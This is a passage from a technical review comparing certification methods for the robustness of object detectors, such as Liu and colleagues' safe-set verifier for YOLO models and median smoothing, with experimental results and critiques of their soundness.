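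The verifier can also calculate the IoU it can guarantee. For each box, it finds the lowest IoU with the true box that the box itself or any of its possible suppressors can have. The highest of these values is the guaranteed IoU. In the example, the value is 0.54 for A, because of B, and 0.25 for B and C, so the guaranteed IoU is 0.54. NMS actually returns A, which has an IoU of 1. The guarantee is lower because the condition counts B as a possible suppressor of A without checking whether C removes B. At a threshold of 0.7, the safe set would be empty even though the returned box matches the true box exactly.

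To bound an IoU, the solver minimises the overlap minus a trial threshold times the union, and repeatedly halves the interval that can contain the minimum IoU. Binary variables represent the minima and maxima in the formula. Liu and colleagues first discard boxes that can't affect the result, so this step takes only 4.9 seconds per object on average.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix misses a case, however. It divides the high-scoring boxes into those that always have the right class and those that only sometimes do, then searches only the second group for suppressors. Suppose a box from 3.5 to 13.5 always has the right class and a higher score than A. Its IoU with A is 0.48, so NMS deletes A and keeps this box. Its IoU with the true box is also 0.48, so the object has disappeared by the 0.5 standard, but the printed procedure would classify A as safe. The definition of the safe set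 handles this case correctly, and the software may too.

### One safe box or a whole candidate set

The top-box rule of Brückner and colleagues requires every candidate box to pass, wherever it lies in the image. The safe set requires only one good box and acceptable outputs from the few boxes that could suppress it. A background box far from the object can't overlap the safe box, so its score doesn't matter. The score of an overlapping box that always has another class doesn't matter either, because NMS works on each class separately.

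Given the same output ranges and thresholds, the safe set succeeds whenever the top-box rule does. Let m again be the box with the highest lower score limit, L*. If the top-box rule gives "robust", m has the right class, fits well and always scores at least L*, which reaches the score threshold. Any box that could suppress m must be able to score at least L*, so it is a candidate, and every candidate fits well. Box m is therefore in the safe set.

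The reverse does not hold in the three-box example. Box C has the highest score but fits the object badly, so the top-box property is false, even though box A keeps the object from disappearing. A proof based on the safe set avoids much of the disagreement between candidates because it establishes a weaker property.

Liu and colleagues' method can still fail when boxes compete. In the earlier example, one of two boxes always detects the object, but which one does so depends on the brightness. The safe set is empty because neither box detects the object in every image. An exhaustive verifier could handle this by splitting the brightness range, but Liu and colleagues' method only removes outputs that seem unreachable.

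They also adapt the second step to stray boxes by checking that every box the detector returns reaches the IoU threshold with some object. They tested this version on ten images with YOLO11x, using uniform noise, Gaussian noise and isolated faulty pixels. It certified between 86% and 92% of the robust detections and none of the non-robust ones. The published 92.31% matches 12 out of 13, so these figures probably rest on only about a dozen detections.

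### Results on full-size detectors

The main experiments cover eight models, the medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. Liu and colleagues drew 100 images with 527 annotated objects from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs. They set ε to 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two brightness levels.

To check the certificates (the "safe" verdicts), they ran each detector on a million more random images. The table shows the results for three of the detectors at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The numbers of certificates were calculated from the published percentages.

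| Model | ε | Robust objects | Of these, certified | Other objects | Of these, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 1/255 | 390 | 370 | 137 | 4 |
| YOLO11x | 2/255 | 379 | 323 | 148 | 2 |
| YOLO11m | 1/255 | 363 | 345 | 164 | 5 |
| YOLO11m | 2/255 | 346 | 322 | 181 | 2 |
| YOLOv3 | 1/255 | 374 | 358 | 153 | 2 |
| YOLOv3 | 2/255 | 365 | 313 | 162 | 0 |

Across all eight models and both values of ε, the method issued 5,487 certificates, and the million-image test contradicted 32 (0.6%) of them. These 32 don't necessarily break the guarantee, because it allows the detector to lose a certified object on up to 20,000 of a million images.

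This is good evidence that analyzing the unsampled outputs helps identify objects that are not robust. A plain test with 194 images would pass most objects that fail on one image in a thousand, while the three-step method rejected nearly all the objects that failed at least once in a million images. However, it also rejected about 7% of the robust ones.

Many of the failures may have been easy to reject, though. For YOLO11x, doubling ε added only 11 objects to the 137 that weren't robust. Most of the 137 were probably too small or too hidden for the detector to find even in the unaltered image, so a verifier could easily reject them.

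The million-image test gives a stronger guarantee than the certificate it checks. If a million random images all pass, we can be 98% confident that the failure rate is below four in a million. The test requires 27 times as many runs of the detector as the certificate does, but it doesn't need a safe set or a solver.

The method took 147 seconds for YOLO11x at ε = 1/255, apparently per image, while the older sampling method took 618 seconds with a million samples. For the smaller YOLO11m, the times were 59 and 469 seconds. Liu and colleagues also tested YOLO11x on 40 photographs from their own autonomous vehicles, with ε a third as large. The method took 32 seconds in that test, and none of its certificates failed the check.

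### Whether the certificates are sound

Brückner and colleagues object that this method "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They are right by the usual definition of soundness, because the million-image test found failures that contradict 32 of the certificates.

But Liu and colleagues don't claim soundness in that sense. They include the tolerated failure rate in the problem definition and state that their approach can't give deterministic guarantees. They argue that a detector that nearly always withstands ordinary sensor noise is acceptable in practice, and that training a network to be robust at every point often makes it much less accurate. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) similarly defends probabilistic guarantees for networks that label every pixel, where exact methods are too slow.

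The words "even for small models" are harder to assess because Brückner and colleagues give no example. Liu and colleagues describe a different third step for small networks, which they present as strictly sound. It bounds the distance to a violation with the same kind of linear bounds that exhaustive verifiers use. It raised the guaranteed IoU when they applied it to the six-layer runway network of Cohen and colleagues.

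The dispute matters most when someone chooses the alteration on purpose. Suppose a box's score depends equally on all 1,228,800 values of a 640 × 640 colour image. If each value changes at random, the changes mostly cancel. An attacker can push every value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up and move the score by 1,920 standard deviations of the random case. The most extreme of 37,000 random images would lie only about four standard deviations from the average. Real networks aren't linear, but the example shows how failing images can exist in every perturbation set and still be far too rare for sampling to find.

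The paper's attack results also suggest that its certified bounds can fail. For each object, Liu and colleagues compared their lower bound on the IoU with the worst value found by projected gradient descent, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose the changes. They take a small difference as a sign of tight bounds. For YOLOv8m at ε = 2/255, the average difference was 0.53. A certified object has a bound between 0.5 and 1, so the attack's result can exceed it by at most 0.5. The attack therefore probably pushed many objects far below their certified IoU. The size of the effect is uncertain, because average differences were only 0.07 to 0.16 in an appendix that varies the NMS thresholds, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the contrast.

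The certificate also applies only to the chosen kind of noise. Liu and colleagues can replace uniform noise with any distribution they can sample independently, but each distribution needs its own certificate. A certificate for independent pixel noise is little evidence of robustness to fog or glare, which alter neighbouring pixels together.

One way to account for attackers again is to combine sampling with robustness tests. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) does this for classifiers by drawing a random sample of inputs and testing robustness around each one. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of classes or the number of values in each input. For a detector, though, a sound test around each sampled image would again have to handle the candidate set.

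### Median smoothing

An earlier method gives a guarantee against attackers by changing the detector. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first certified defence for object detectors. Their method runs an existing detector on many noisy copies of an image and returns the median of each coordinate. The guarantee applies only to this combined, "smoothed" detector.

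The median is useful because a small change to the image can't move it far. Chiang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s and consider every alteration whose straight-line length, measured over all pixel values together, is below r. For any such alteration, the new median of a coordinate lies between two percentiles of the values from the original image's noisy copies:

lower percentile = Φ(−r/s), upper percentile = Φ(r/s),

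where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. They use s = 0.25 and r = 0.36, which gives 7.5% and 92.5%. If 92.5% of the noisy copies put a box's left edge below pixel 50, no permitted alteration can move the median left edge beyond pixel 50. An average wouldn't work as well, because a few extreme values can shift it, and the average of two separate boxes is a box around neither object.

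The percentiles are estimated from 2,000 noisy copies, so each bound holds with 99.999% confidence rather than certainty. Subject to that confidence level, the certificate covers every alteration within the radius, including the worst one. Liu and colleagues' certificate covers only most alterations, but it applies to the original detector, whereas this one applies to a detector that takes 2,000 times as long to run.

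Competition between boxes also complicates sampling. Taking a percentile of each coordinate requires a fixed place for it in the detector's list of boxes, but the list's length and order can change from one noisy copy to the next. Suppose two cars have left edges at pixels 10 and 200, and the noise reverses their order in 10% of the copies. The first place in the list contains 10 in 90% of the copies and 200 in the rest. Its 92.5th percentile is 200, so the certified range for the first car's left edge stretches from 10 to 200, even though the detector found both cars correctly in every copy.

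Changes in the number of boxes cause similar problems. One extra box near the start of the list shifts every later box by one place. When a copy has too few boxes, the method fills the empty places with infinity, so a box missing from more than 7.5% of the copies has no finite upper bound.

Chiang and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting the boxes and grouping them by class and by the cells of a 3 × 3 grid over the image. A dog detected in only some of the copies then no longer shifts the cars' positions in the sorted list. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision on 5,000 COCO images at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and how much of it the certificates guarantee under attack.

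| Detector | Average precision | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.66% | none |
| Smoothed, sorted by score | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| Smoothed, sorted by location | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Smoothed, grouped, sorted by score | 30.32% | 3.97% |
| Smoothed, grouped, sorted by location | 32.04% | 4.18% |

Grouping more than triples the certified precision, so much of the loss comes from having to keep track of several boxes. Sorting by score usually does worse than sorting by location, probably because noise easily reverses two similar scores but hardly moves the boxes. All these figures were obtained with a program that removes noise before detection. Without it, the last row falls to 9.49% and 0.44%.

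Even the best certified figure is very low. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues think the bounds are probably loose and the detector is much more robust than they can prove.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) later extended median smoothing, in *COMMIT*, to driving systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner. They mostly avoid the problem of several boxes by certifying only the vehicle in front, using the box with the highest confidence. In simulation, when the vehicle could rotate, they reached 100% certified detection and 53.23% on their certified IoU measure. They consider extending the method to several objects straightforward if the boxes are aligned first, but the low certified precision in Chiang and colleagues' results suggests that alignment is the difficult part.

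Liu and colleagues compared median smoothing with their own method on 50 COCO images, using YOLO11x and Gaussian noise. At the smaller noise level, 99% of each method's certificates passed the check at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 98% passed at 0.7. At twice that noise level, all of their method's certificates passed at both thresholds, compared with 96% of median smoothing's at 0.5 and 97% at 0.7. Their method's IoU bounds were also 0.02 to 0.06 closer to the attack results.

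These differences are small, and the test favours the newer method because the test checks the certificates against random noise. Median smoothing is designed to withstand the worst alteration within a radius, but at these noise levels certifying that protection takes a very large number of samples. Liu and colleagues estimate about 3.9 billion for a radius of 2/255 with the smaller amount of noise. That radius is a straight-line distance, so changing a single pixel value by two brightness levels would use all of it.
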